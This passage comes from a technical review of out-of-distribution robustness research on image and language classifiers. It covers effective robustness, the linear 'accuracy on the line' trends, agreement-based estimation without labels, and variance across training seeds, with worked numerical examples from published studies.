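So the steep part of the curve doesn't show that newer models had become robust. Extending a single line fitted to the weaker models would make every strong network seem to have a very large ρ. Measured against the two-part line, robustness interventions on the ResNet-50 made little difference. Taori and colleagues also concluded that choosing images to defeat a particular model doesn't necessarily produce a harder test in the long run, because later models close the gap faster than on ordinary dataset shifts.

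### Does robustness to artificial changes carry over?

Synthetic shifts are easy to make, and many robustness methods of the late 2010s targeted them, often successfully. A ResNet-50 trained with two kinds of image alteration, DeepAugment and AugMix, has a ρ of 14.2 on corrupted ImageNet images but −0.08 on ImageNetV2.

To see whether this was typical, Taori and colleagues computed every model's ρ on each synthetic and each natural shift, left out the standard models, and correlated the results. For ImageNetV2, the correlation was 0.24 with average robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial attacks. The appendix covers all seven natural shifts (its figures for ImageNetV2 differ by 0.01):

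| Natural shift | Correlation with corruption robustness | Correlation with attack robustness |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.25 | −0.04 |
| ObjectNet | 0.06 | −0.19 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, anchor frames | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust, anchor frames | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, neighbouring frames | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| YTBB-Robust, neighbouring frames | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.02 | −0.12 |

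The abstract reports "little to no transfer" from synthetic to natural shifts in many cases. That describes ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A well, but it understates the transfer to the video datasets, as a NeurIPS reviewer also noticed. The figure for ImageNetV2 is low partly because most models have a ρ within about a point of zero there and each measured accuracy is uncertain by almost a point, so even a real link would look weak.

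Training on a type of altered image may add little robustness, even if accuracy on those images correlates strongly with ImageNetV2 results. Accuracy on images with changed brightness has one of the strongest correlations (0.56 in one version of the test), but a ResNet-50 trained on such images has a ρ of −0.28, against −0.36 for its baseline.

Ignoring ID accuracy can make two measures look closely linked when they are hardly related. According to Taori and colleagues, earlier work by Gu and colleagues had found correlations near 0.95 between robustness on video and accuracy under colour changes. Better models do well on both, so the two rise together even if neither affects the other. When Taori and colleagues accounted for ID accuracy and used more carefully cleaned videos, the correlations were between about 0.1 and 0.5. For example, a network trained on images with altered colour saturation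 lost only 1 point under saturation changes, compared with 12 for the baseline, but on video frames it lost 18 points and the baseline lost 19.

### Paintings, toys and blurry photographs

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Basart, Hendrycks and colleagues (2020) looked for counterexamples. Their main test set, ImageNet-R, contains 30,000 paintings, toys, sculptures, embroideries and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. These differ from ImageNet's images, whose annotators had instructions to accept only photographs, but the shift counts as natural because the renditions are unmodified.

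They trained several versions of a ResNet-50. AugMix combines simple edits at random. DeepAugment passes each training image through a second network that outputs images, and randomly distorts that network's internal weights, which gives strange but recognisable pictures. Converted from error rates to accuracies, the results were:

| Model | ImageNet, same 200 classes (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | Change on ImageNet-R from ResNet-50 (points) |
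|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.1 | 36.1 | – |
| + pretraining on ImageNet-21K, about 10 times the data | 93.0 | 37.2 | +1.1 |
| + adversarial training | 74.9 | 31.4 | −4.7 |
| + AugMix | 92.9 | 41.1 | +5.0 |
| + DeepAugment | 92.5 | 42.2 | +6.1 |
| + DeepAugment and AugMix | 92.0 | 46.8 | +10.7 |
| ResNet-101 (larger standard model) | 92.9 | 39.3 | +3.2 |

Combining DeepAugment and AugMix adds almost 11 points with practically no change in ID accuracy, so nearly all of it is a robustness gain. AugMix alone gains 5 points, but a ResNet-101 with the same ID accuracy gains 3.2 points without any intervention. Pretraining on more data gains a point over the ResNet-50 but is still about two points below the ResNet-101.

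When Taori and colleagues added ImageNet-R to their testbed, they found the same exception. A larger network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix had a ρ of 11.2. The highest ρ without extra data, 22.7, came from a network that combined adversarial training with layers for filtering out noise. Its τ was also positive, at 5.7, unlike that of the adversarially trained ResNet-50 in the table. Its ρ still overstates the improvement. If the network it was based on lay near the trend, about 17 of the 22.7 points only offset the drop in OOD accuracy that the trend predicts from lower ID accuracy.

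Networks trained on extra data reached a ρ of up to 29.1, but it is unclear how much their training data differed from the test images. Instagram contains many drawings and paintings, so a model trained on a billion Instagram images may have seen many renditions before the test. Basart and colleagues could not inspect those training images, so they could not determine whether ImageNet-R was a distribution shift for that model.

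"The Many Faces of Robustness" found more support for synthetic training in 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr. Every method that improved accuracy on artificial blur also improved it on real blur. However, the paper reported error rates without adjusting for in-distribution accuracy, and most of the single methods did no better than a ResNet-152, which classified 45.7% of the blurry photographs correctly. Only the combination of DeepAugment and AugMix was clearly ahead, at 48.3%.

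The same methods failed on other natural shifts. On photographs of shopfronts, a ResNet-50 trained on North American images correctly classified 72.8% of those from North America and 43.3% of those from France. AugMix raised the French figure to 44.6%, and DeepAugment lowered it to 40.9%. On photographs of clothing with changed viewpoint, zoom or occlusion, no method gained much beyond what better ID performance would explain. Basart and colleagues concluded that robustness is "multivariate", meaning that no single property of a model determines its performance on every shift. In their reading, altered training images help when a shift changes texture and fine detail, as in paintings and blurry photographs, but help little when the objects themselves look different.

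This largely settles the disagreement with Taori and colleagues, who based their broad claim on the natural shifts they had at first. Their later analysis supports the narrower reading. Across all the non-standard models, corruption robustness had a correlation of only 0.35 with ρ on ImageNet-R, but the correlation was 0.76 among interventions other than adversarial training. The finding also means that ρ on one test set is a poor guide to ρ on another, since DeepAugment would have looked worthless if it had been tested only on ImageNetV2.

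### Looking for a property that robust models share

The models above the trend may have something measurable in common, even if no training method works everywhere. In *Models Out Of Line*, Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022) looked for such a property in two collections of models. The first contained CIFAR-10 networks of three designs, trained with different image alterations and pruned by different methods to remove 50% to 95% of their weights. The second contained 28 standard ImageNet models, five from a leaderboard for corrupted images, and 33 based on CLIP, a family of models trained on captioned images.

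They tested how well several properties predicted OOD accuracy, including ID accuracy and the norm of the Jacobian, which measures how strongly a model's output reacts to tiny changes in the input. They also designed new measures based on the Fourier transform, which breaks an image into wave patterns, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). Phases carry most of the edges and shapes that people use to recognise objects, so changing the amplitudes makes a picture look odd, but people can still identify it.

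For each test, they took two images and moved the amplitudes of the first towards those of the second in 100 steps, keeping its phases fixed. They measured the step at which the model's answer first changed and how smoothly its predictions varied along the way. A robust model's answer should change later, and its predictions should vary more smoothly.

For the CLIP models, these measures often explained at least 90% of the variation in OOD accuracy, and they did better than ID accuracy. However, the evidence is limited because the 33 models are not independent. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues started with only three pairs of networks and blended the weights of each pair in different proportions.

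No measure did as well on the CIFAR-10 networks. ID accuracy predicted OOD accuracy for mild shifts such as CIFAR-10.1, but often failed for pixelation and fine-grained noise. The Jacobian norm was rarely useful. Pruning methods that search for a good subnetwork inside an untrained network made models more robust to fine-grained noise. They also sometimes reversed the trend, so that higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy. None of the measures explained most of this behaviour, and Fridovich-Keil and colleagues concluded that no known property consistently accounts for effective robustness.

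They also fitted a separate line to each network design and drew it fainter the worse it fitted, so readers can see where distance from the line is meaningful. This suggests a practical answer to the NeurIPS reviewers' question about what to do when the trend doesn't fit, but it makes ρ depend on which design's line is used as the baseline.

They also announced RobustNets, a public collection of their CIFAR-10 networks with varying effective robustness. Models above the trend were so rare that they wanted others to be able to look for the missing explanation.

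## Thousands of models on other datasets: when a straight line appears and why

Effective robustness is a distance from a trend, so it means little on data without one. Before 2021, most of the evidence for straight lines came from reproduced test sets such as ImageNetV2 and from common convolutional networks. For *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and ran about 100,000 evaluations, many on networks saved partway through training.

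The models included some that predate deep learning, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers, which give an image the label of the most similar training image, and random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. Both work directly on the pixels and are far less accurate than modern networks, so they extend the plot to lower in-distribution accuracies.

### Ten shifts with a trend

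The table gives the R² of a straight line on probit axes:

| ID data | OOD data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a second reproduction | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, same classes but images from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10, nine shared classes, images from ImageNet | 456 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
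| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with changed brightness | 519 | 0.940 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| YCB-Objects | Same objects, other background textures | 39 | 0.975 |
| FMoW satellite images, 2002–2013 | FMoW, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam wildlife photos | Other cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam wildlife photos | Other cameras, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

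The last four rows matter most for the claim that the line is general, because these datasets are not reproductions of a benchmark. In YCB-Objects, a model must estimate the position and orientation of a household object in a computer-rendered image. An estimate counts as correct if it places the object's points, on average, within 10% of the object's diameter from their true positions. In FMoW, a model must classify what a building or piece of land is used for. Miller and colleagues measured OOD accuracy on FMoW in whichever of five world regions the model's accuracy was lowest, usually Africa, but the average over all regions also gave a line.

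The iWildCam task is to name the animal in a photograph from an automatic camera, and the OOD photographs come from cameras at new locations. Many of the 182 classes are rare, so the score is macro F1, the average of the per-class F1 scores.

Miller and colleagues added weak networks and four classical methods to the ImageNet testbed of Taori and colleagues. The trend fitted to standard networks predicted the accuracy of the classical methods fairly well on ImageNetV2, but less well on ObjectNet, the YTBB-Robust frames and ImageNet-A.

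### What moves a model along the line

To test the usual ways of improving a model, Miller and colleagues varied one thing at a time in a few kinds of model. They changed the network's depth, the learning rate and the strength of regularisation (a penalty that keeps a model simple). They tested a network after each of 350 passes through the training data, and they trained models on random subsets of CIFAR-10, from 1,000 to 40,000 of the full 50,000 images. Changing these settings, the length of training or the amount of data moved models far along the line for CIFAR-10.2 but hardly away from it, with an R² of 0.99 in each case. The satellite, object-pose, fog and CINIC-10 data gave similar results.

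On these datasets, then, a larger network or a longer training run brings an accuracy gain but no robustness gain. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a test of image classifiers under gradually increasing disturbances, also found that larger models lost less accuracy, but that this advantage disappeared after correcting for ID accuracy. Within DeiT3, a family of vision transformers, the correlation between size and OOD accuracy was negative (−0.36) after the same correction.

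Replacing some of a network's answers with random guesses can move it above the line while making it less accurate on both datasets. A network with 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 88% on CIFAR-10.1 would fall to 52.5% and 49% if a randomly chosen half of its answers were replaced with random guesses among the ten classes. On a probit line with a slope of 1 through the original network, an ordinary model with 52.5% ID accuracy would score about 34% on CIFAR-10.1, so the altered network has a ρ of about 15 points. Its τ is −39 points. Miller and colleagues describe this kind of mixture and say they knew of no other model trained only on ID data that strayed substantially from the line on shifts like these.

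### A high R² can hide errors that matter

R² compares the models' distances from the line with the spread of their scores:

R² = 1 − (variance of the residuals) / (variance of the OOD accuracies)

A residual is a model's vertical distance from the line. Suppose the residuals have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. R² then depends entirely on how different the models are from one another:

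| Standard deviation of OOD accuracies | Standard deviation of residuals | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 1 point | 0.9975 |
| 10 points | 1 point | 0.99 |
| 5 points | 1 point | 0.96 |
| 2 points | 1 point | 0.75 |

The models are equally close to the line in every row. If the residuals are normally distributed, about a third of the models are more than a point from the line, even in the first row. Adding nearest-neighbour classifiers to a plot of good networks can therefore raise R² without making the prediction for any good network more precise.

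The R² of 0.996 for ImageNetV2 allows errors of this size. If OOD accuracies were spread evenly on the probit scale between 10% and 80%, that R² would leave residuals with a standard deviation of 0.039 probit units. For a model with 70% OOD accuracy, this is 1.3 percentage points, which is as large as most of the ρ values that Taori and colleagues found on this test set.

*Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (Mania and Sra, 2020) reports straight-line fits for 66 ImageNet models tested on ImageNetV2. On plain axes, R² is 0.988 and the largest residual is 4.4 points. On probit axes, R² is 0.998 and the largest residual is 1 point. The R² values are almost the same, but the line on plain axes would give at least one model a ρ of more than 4 points, positive or negative, only because the line has the wrong shape.

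A few outliers can also produce a high R². *ODP-Bench* (2025), which compares methods for predicting OOD accuracy, shows a plot in which several models with accuracies below 40% raise R², although the method ranks the models poorly. The benchmark uses rank correlation instead. This solves the outlier problem but doesn't help with ρ, because models can be ranked perfectly and still lie far from a line. R² is still the usual test of whether a line exists, as *Data Curation Matters* (2025), a study of tabular data, notes.

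A low R² can also mislead. The wildlife models trained from scratch have an R² of only 0.536, but their scores are very uncertain. Among those trained without weight decay (a form of regularisation), every error bar except AlexNet's reaches the line. The low R² could therefore reflect either a loose trend or imprecise measurements of a tight one.

Miller and colleagues also state their hypothesis without R². They conjecture that for CIFAR-10.1, ImageNetV2 and some similar shifts, every model trained in the standard way on the ID training set has a true OOD accuracy within one percentage point of the probit line. This is a much stronger claim than a high R². It is also harder to test, because CIFAR-10.1 has only about 2,000 images, which makes a measured accuracy of 85% uncertain by about 1.6 percentage points either way. Part of that error is common to all models, so it shifts the whole line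 rather than moving individual models away from it.

### A line from a random shift

Older theory doesn't predict these lines. It typically gives an upper limit on the accuracy gap that depends on how much the two data sources differ. Models within that limit could lie anywhere in a band around the diagonal, but the actual models lie close to a straight line well below it.

Miller and colleagues built a simple mathematical model that does produce a line. It has two equally common classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. Each example is a list of d numbers x, drawn from a normal distribution with mean y·μ and standard deviation σ in every direction. The OOD data have the same form, with

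μ′ = α·μ + c·Δ and σ′ = γ·σ

The factor α shrinks or stretches the difference between the classes, and γ changes the amount of noise. Δ is a direction chosen completely at random, and c is the size of the push in that direction. (The original paper writes β for c.)

A linear classifier multiplies each number in x by a weight, adds up the results and answers according to the sign. If u is its list of weights scaled to length 1, its ID accuracy is the probability that the noise fails to flip the sign:

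acc_ID = Φ(u·μ / σ)

Replacing μ and σ with their shifted values and applying the probit to both sides gives

probit(acc_OOD) = (α/γ) · probit(acc_ID) + (c/(γσ)) · (u·Δ)

The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ, the same for every classifier. The second is the classifier's deviation from the line, and it depends on how closely its weights happen to align with the random push. In high dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so u·Δ is typically about 1/√d. The theorem makes this precise. With probability at least 1 − δ,

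|probit(acc_OOD) − (α/γ) · probit(acc_ID)| ≤ (c/(γσ)) · √(2 ln(2/δ) / d)

Miller and colleagues used d = 100,000, σ = 0.032, α = 0.7, c = 0.5 and γ = 1 in their simulation. A classifier with 90% ID accuracy has a probit of 1.28. Multiplying this by 0.7 gives 0.90, which corresponds to 81.5% OOD accuracy. The typical deviation of 0.05 probit units changes that accuracy by about 1.3 points. By the theorem, the OOD accuracy is between 77.7% and 84.9% with 95% probability. With a hundredth of the dimensions, the deviations would be ten times as large.

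The theorem assumes that the classifier is independent of Δ. The classifier may depend on the ID training data in any way, but nothing in its training may carry information about the direction of the shift. Extra training data from another source could therefore move a model off the line, because it may contain hints about Δ. In a simulation with such data, classifiers gained OOD accuracy and lost some ID accuracy. An adversary who knows the classifier can also break this independence by choosing Δ to hurt it. With the values above, a push 3% as long, aimed directly against the 90% classifier, would lower its OOD accuracy from 81.5% to about 66%.

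The proof covers only linear classifiers and two classes, although nearest neighbours and random forests followed the same line in the simulation. No one can measure α, γ or Δ from a collection of photographs, so the model cannot predict which real datasets will show a line. It improves on the skill-and-difficulty sketch by Recht and colleagues by describing the data themselves, so researchers can change the data and see when the linear relationship no longer holds.

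### A line from shared successes

Mania and Sra instead start by comparing the models' answers. On ImageNet, a better model correctly classifies nearly every image that a weaker one does. If two models with accuracies of 60% and 80% made their mistakes independently, the weaker would be right and the stronger wrong on 12% of images. Among the 66 real models, this share was below 9% for every pair and below 5% for 76% of pairs.

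Suppose first that there are no exceptions at all. Three models with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% then divide the images into bands. All three models are right on 60% of the images, only the better two on another 10%, and only the best on a further 10%. The rest defeat them all. A new test set changes the size of each band:

| | All three right | Only the better two right | Only the best right | Accuracies of the three models |
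|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old test set | 60% | 10% | 10% | 60%, 70%, 80% |
| New test set, even change | 48% | 11% | 11% | 48%, 59%, 70% |
| New test set, uneven change | 50% | 40% | 0% | 50%, 90%, 90% |

In the second row, both middle bands have grown by the same factor, 1.1, and the models lie exactly on a line with that slope. In the third row, Mania and Sra's example, the middle model is 20 points above the line through the other two. So a second condition for a line is that the bands change by similar factors.

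To check this on real data, they took every set of three among the 66 models and computed the share of images with each pattern of right and wrong answers, leaving out the patterns in which all three are right or all three are wrong. This gave 274,560 shares. With an allowance of less than one percentage point, no share fell by more than 31% or rose by more than 38% from ImageNet to ImageNetV2. For perfectly ordered models with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, changes of this size can put the middle model at most 5.5 points from the line through the other two. Moving the line towards the middle model leaves all three within 2.7 points of it.

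Real models are not perfectly ordered. If a weaker model can beat a stronger one on up to 5% of images, the limit after moving the line rises to 4.2 points. If there is no ordering and the three models make independent mistakes, the same amount of change allows the middle model to be 16 points off the line through the other two. This explanation therefore depends largely on the models getting the same images right.

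The limits are loose, though, compared with the largest residual from the probit line, which is 1 point. Mania and Sra get closer by ignoring the 5% of shares that change most, which lowers the limit for three nearly ordered models from 4.2 to 2.3 points. The guarantee is poor on CIFAR-10 because some small shares nearly triple between the old and new test sets. The line is just as straight there, so something else must be contributing.

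Under this explanation, a model above the line could get right many images that stronger models miss, or it could be right on a group of images that is much more common in the new data and that earlier models had not revealed. Either way, it must differ from the models that set the trend, so a slightly better network of the usual kind would not rise above the line. Mania and Sra could not say why ordinary models are so alike, or whether the cause is their training data or their design.

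### Noise and repeated images

The Gaussian model predicts that some kinds of noise move classifiers off a common line. Suppose two classifiers both have 90% ID accuracy, but one relies on features with a variance of 0.5 and the other on features with a variance of 0.005. Adding noise with a variance of 0.125 to every feature divides the first classifier's probit by √(1 + 0.125/0.5) = 1.12 and the second's by √(1 + 0.125/0.005) = 5.1, so their accuracies fall to 87% and 60%. If the noise instead multiplied every variance by the same factor, it would divide both probits by the same number, and the classifiers would stay on a common line.

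Miller and colleagues tried both kinds of noise on CIFAR-10 images. Isotropic noise, which changes every pixel independently and by a similar amount, gave an R² of 0.44. Noise with the covariance of real CIFAR-10 images, which tends to change neighbouring pixels together, gave 0.93. This supports the theory, though 0.93 is below the values for CIFAR-10.1 and fog. The theory also doesn't explain why the same corruptions generally give straighter lines on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

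How a test set is assembled can also spoil the trend. For an earlier version of iWildCam, the curators randomly split photographs from the training cameras between the training set and the ID test set. Wildlife cameras take pictures in bursts, so some test images were nearly identical to training images. On this version, the fine-tuned models had similarly high ID scores but very different OOD scores, so they formed a nearly vertical column on the plot. The newer version splits the photographs by date, and the trend is much clearer. In both versions the OOD photographs come from unseen cameras, so the difference is probably due mainly to the ID test set, although a few training settings also changed.

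Having too few distinct test images has a similar effect. Miller and colleagues built test sets of 10,000 images by making altered copies of a smaller number of aeroplane and cat images. With only one or two originals per class, the points scattered widely, but with hundreds they fit a line much better (R² rose from 0.66 to 0.94). Repetition in the training set weakened the fit much less, with an R² of 0.89 for two originals per class. A lack of distinct images may partly explain why Camelyon17, whose tumour images come from only 50 slides, shows no clear line.

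### When pretraining changes the line

Many of the networks had learned from ImageNet before their training on the task. This raised their accuracy on both test sets in all three comparisons, but it changed the trend in only one:

- On CIFAR-10.2, the fine-tuned networks lay on the same line as networks trained from scratch.
- On the satellite images, they also stayed on that line.
- On the wildlife photographs, they formed a line of their own.

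Miller and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from what models can learn from ImageNet. Its photographs show objects from many angles, which may help with images from a wildlife camera in a new position. Satellite images are all taken from straight above, so there is less to gain. This explanation fits the Gaussian model, in which outside data help if they contain information about the shift, but nobody tested the conjecture directly.

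The wildlife networks also show why it helps to report τ alongside ρ. Fine-tuned networks with weight decay seemed to lie above the line for those without it, but the networks that scored best on both test sets used no weight decay.

An ImageNet network can classify CIFAR-10 images zero-shot, without training on CIFAR-10, because each CIFAR-10 class corresponds to one or more ImageNet classes and the network's choices can be restricted to those. Such networks formed a separate line, closer to the diagonal but still below it. Miller and colleagues infer that training on CIFAR-10 causes part of the accuracy gap, because networks learn patterns that fit the old images better, and that the rest arises because the new images are harder for current methods. However, neither test set is in-distribution for a zero-shot network, so its height above the CIFAR-10 trend doesn't measure robustness alone.

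Networks with an intermediate amount of exposure to the task deviated less from the line. One group, which learned the ten classes only from ImageNet pictures, was above the line but closer to it than the zero-shot networks. A network that also learned from unlabelled images in Tiny Images, the source of CIFAR-10 and both reproductions, was exactly on the line. Two other networks trained with unlabelled Tiny Images were above the line on CIFAR-10.1 and below it on CIFAR-10.2, so the sign of ρ depended on the reproduction.

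### Four patterns in fine-tuned networks

Most of the shifts in *Accuracy on the Line* produced a line, but they were not a random sample. Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) tested a wider range of shifts in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*. They fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks, using nine designs pretrained on ImageNet, on data from ten tasks. They combined 36 datasets into 172 pairs of ID and OOD data.

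They found four typical patterns:

| Pattern | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Rising line | Trained on clip art, tested on sketches | OOD accuracy rises with ID accuracy |
| Vertical column | Trained on sketches, tested on photographs | Nearly equal ID accuracy, very different OOD accuracy |
| Flat line near zero | Trained on infographics, tested on quick doodles | Nothing carries over, whatever the ID accuracy |
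| Cloud | Wildlife photographs from one location, tested at another | Almost no relation |

Only some of the pairs showed a clear line. Where the points formed vertical columns, ID accuracy was usually close to 100%, and the plots use linear axes, which squeeze such scores together. Probit axes would spread the columns out, but probably not into lines. Wenzel and colleagues point out that if the ID test were merely too easy, the same designs should rank highest on every OOD dataset, but the order looked largely random.

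OOD accuracy did not systematically fall as ID accuracy rose in any of the 172 pairs, although later studies did observe this on other data. ID accuracy was the best predictor of OOD accuracy among the measures that need only ID data, but accuracy on another OOD dataset was a better predictor. ID accuracy therefore remains a sensible guide for choosing a model, even where the points are too scattered for ρ to be informative.

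Wenzel and colleagues also computed something close to ρ by fitting a line for each pair and taking the residuals. They then checked which other measures predicted the residuals. Robustness to adversarial attacks had practically no predictive value, and accuracy on artificially corrupted images had little. Taori and colleagues had found much the same for ImageNetV2. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) also takes residuals for language models before comparing their results on two OOD test sets.

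A ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, ViT-B, had the same average ID error across all the tasks, 12.4%, but the transformer's average OOD error was lower, at 38.4% compared with 40.6%. This may reflect a difference between the designs, but the gap of 2.2 points is only about twice its standard error. The transformer was also pretrained on a larger dataset, ImageNet-21k, so its advantage might not come from its design.

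### Finding the line without labels

People who deploy a model often have plenty of new images but no labels for them, so they cannot measure OOD accuracy. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek and colleagues (2022) showed how to estimate the line from the predictions of several networks. The agreement of two networks is the share of images to which they give the same label, right or wrong. Baek and colleagues found that when ID and OOD accuracy form a line, ID and OOD agreement usually do too, with almost the same slope and intercept.

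To estimate a network's OOD accuracy, one measures the agreement of many pairs of networks on both datasets, fits a line to those points and applies it to the network's ID accuracy. Two invented pairs are enough to show the arithmetic:

| | ID (%) | OOD (%) | ID, probit | OOD, probit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement of networks 1 and 2 | 70 | 58 | 0.524 | 0.202 |
| Agreement of networks 3 and 4 | 85 | 75 | 1.036 | 0.674 |
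| Accuracy of a network to be judged | 90 | 81.6 (estimated) | 1.282 | 0.901 |

The line through the two pairs has a slope of 0.92 and an intercept of −0.28, which gives the estimate in the last row. Only the 90% figure required labels, and those labels were for ID images.

*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) describes earlier work on two networks that differ only in random choices such as their initial weights. On ID data, they agree with each other about as often as each agrees with the true labels. This makes some of the result less surprising, but it was not obvious that the relation would survive a distribution shift. Random forests and nearest neighbours also fall on the accuracy line, but Baek and colleagues report that the accuracy and agreement lines match only for neural networks.

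The agreement points provide a check on the method. If they don't form a line, the accuracies probably don't either, and the estimate is unreliable. This check is useful but cannot be conclusive. If the new data contained a group of images that every network mislabels in the same way, accuracy would fall without a drop in agreement, and no one could detect this without labels. Baek and colleagues do not claim that the pattern is universal, and the survey confirms that neither kind of line appears under all shifts.

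*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) adapts the method to large pretrained models. Newer estimators use different methods. *ALSA* (2025) uses the raw scores a network gives each class. Its average error stayed below 10 points on every dataset in its main comparison, while every other method exceeded 10 points on at least one. An error of several points is acceptable for a warning that a model is failing on new data, but it is larger than most of the ρ values on ImageNetV2.

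Even if the line were exact, agreement could not replace labelled OOD data for measuring robustness. It estimates each network's OOD accuracy as the value the trend predicts, so every network gets a ρ of zero by construction, including any whose true accuracy is above the line.

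## Repeated training runs: how much of the distance from the trend is chance

In most of these plots, each point represents a single training run. The run's random seed determines random choices such as the network's initial weights and the order of the training examples. Training again with another seed gives a different network and so a different point. If the new point is higher at the same ID accuracy, ρ has increased even though the method is the same.

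### One method, very different networks

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Every run started from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the order of the examples and the initial weights of a small classifier on top.

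Their OOD test was HANS, which includes sentence pairs on which common shortcuts fail. For example, a model may predict that a sentence implies any other sentence made up of its words. Such a model will predict that "The doctor was paid by the actor" implies "The doctor paid the actor."

| Test | Lowest run (%) | Highest run (%) | Mean (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.6 | 84.8 | about 84 | under 0.5 |
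| HANS, all pairs on which the same-words shortcut fails | 5 | 55 | 28 | 12 |
| – subject and object swapped | 0 | 66 | 19 | 17 |
| – added prepositional phrase | 4 | 76 | 41 | 18 |
| – passive sentences | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

On the plot, these runs would form a column 1.2 points wide and 50 points high. If the trend passed through the average run, the best run would have a ρ of about 27 and the worst a ρ of about −23. Large variation was limited to some sentence types. Every run failed on passive sentences, and the standard deviation was at most 4 points on the other five main categories of HANS.

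The MNLI results did not show these differences. On average, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the MNLI examples, and all 100 runs were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 examples and wrong on another 526. Yet the runs had apparently learned two kinds of solution. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues later found that the runs that did well on the same-words examples and those that did badly lie in separate basins, which are regions of weight settings separated by a barrier of higher error.

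A task is underspecified if several solutions fit the training data equally well, so that chance decides which one a network learns. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) treats this as a problem for the whole field. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) calls the Camelyon17 dataset "severely underspecified". The task is to decide whether a patch of tissue contains a tumour, and the OOD patches come from a hospital absent from the training set. *WILDS* (2020), which introduced this version of the dataset, trained the same network with ten random seeds and found a standard deviation of 6.4 points in OOD accuracy. Its leaderboard therefore requires ten runs for Camelyon17 and only three for other datasets.

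Different networks vary even more. In *Accuracy on the Line*, models with an ID accuracy of 95% on Camelyon17 had OOD accuracies from about 50%, the level of random guessing, to 95%. The results still varied widely after Miller and colleagues averaged ten runs of each model. Seeds alone can't explain that, because if every model had a standard deviation of 6.4 points between runs, the standard deviation for averages of ten would be 6.4 / √10 = 2.0 points. The models must therefore also differ in ways that ID accuracy doesn't measure. Strongly augmenting the training images reduced the variation but didn't remove it, and pretraining on ImageNet didn't strengthen the link between ID and OOD accuracy.

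Newer systems show similar variation. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) reports six training runs of a speech-recognition model. Their word error rates differed by at most 0.04 points on LibriSpeech, the source of the training data, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings. ID and OOD variation were closer in *Sherpa* (2026), which trains language models to teach other models. It reports standard deviations of 1.6 points for ID accuracy and 2.6 for OOD accuracy, but these come from only three runs, too few to estimate either well.

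### Luck on the test set and real differences

Two runs can differ in measured accuracy without differing in quality. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained a small network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.15 points across runs, and the highest was 1.4 points above the lowest. Jordan then split the test set into two halves of 5,000 images. The quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other.

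The runs' errors on different images were also nearly independent. For example, 36.2% of runs classified one image correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. If these results were independent, 0.362 × 0.607 = 22.0% of runs would get both right. The actual share was 21.8%.

A run's score is therefore a bit like the total from many coin flips, with a different coin for each image. Test-set variance measures how much accuracy on one fixed set of images varies between runs, and it includes the luck of those flips. Distribution-wise variance measures how much accuracy would vary between runs if they were tested on unlimited images from the same source.

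Jordan's second theorem shows how to estimate distribution-wise variance from a finite test set. Let eᵢ be 1 if a run misclassifies image i and 0 if not. The error rate is the average of the eᵢ over n images, so its variance between runs is

Var(error rate) = (1/n²) · Σᵢ Var(eᵢ) + (1/n²) · Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cov(eᵢ, eⱼ)

The first sum is the coin-flip noise. It contributes to the variance even if all runs are equally good, but its contribution shrinks as the test set grows. The covariances are positive on average if some runs are better than others on many images at once. Distribution-wise variance is the expected covariance for two images drawn independently from the source. To estimate it, one subtracts the coin-flip noise and rescales, because n(n − 1) ordered pairs remain:

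σ̂² = n/(n − 1) · [Var(error rate) − (1/n²) · Σᵢ Var(eᵢ)]

If a share εᵢ of the runs misclassifies image i, then Var(eᵢ) = εᵢ(1 − εᵢ). For the CIFAR-10 networks, the standard deviation would be 0.145 points if errors were independent, and the measured value was 0.149. The squares of these values differ by about 0.0012, so the distribution-wise standard deviation is roughly 0.034 points (0.033 from Jordan's unrounded figures). For networks trained for only 4 passes through the data instead of 64, independent errors would give 0.22 points, and the measured value was 0.56. Their distribution-wise standard deviation is 0.52 points, so those runs did differ in quality.

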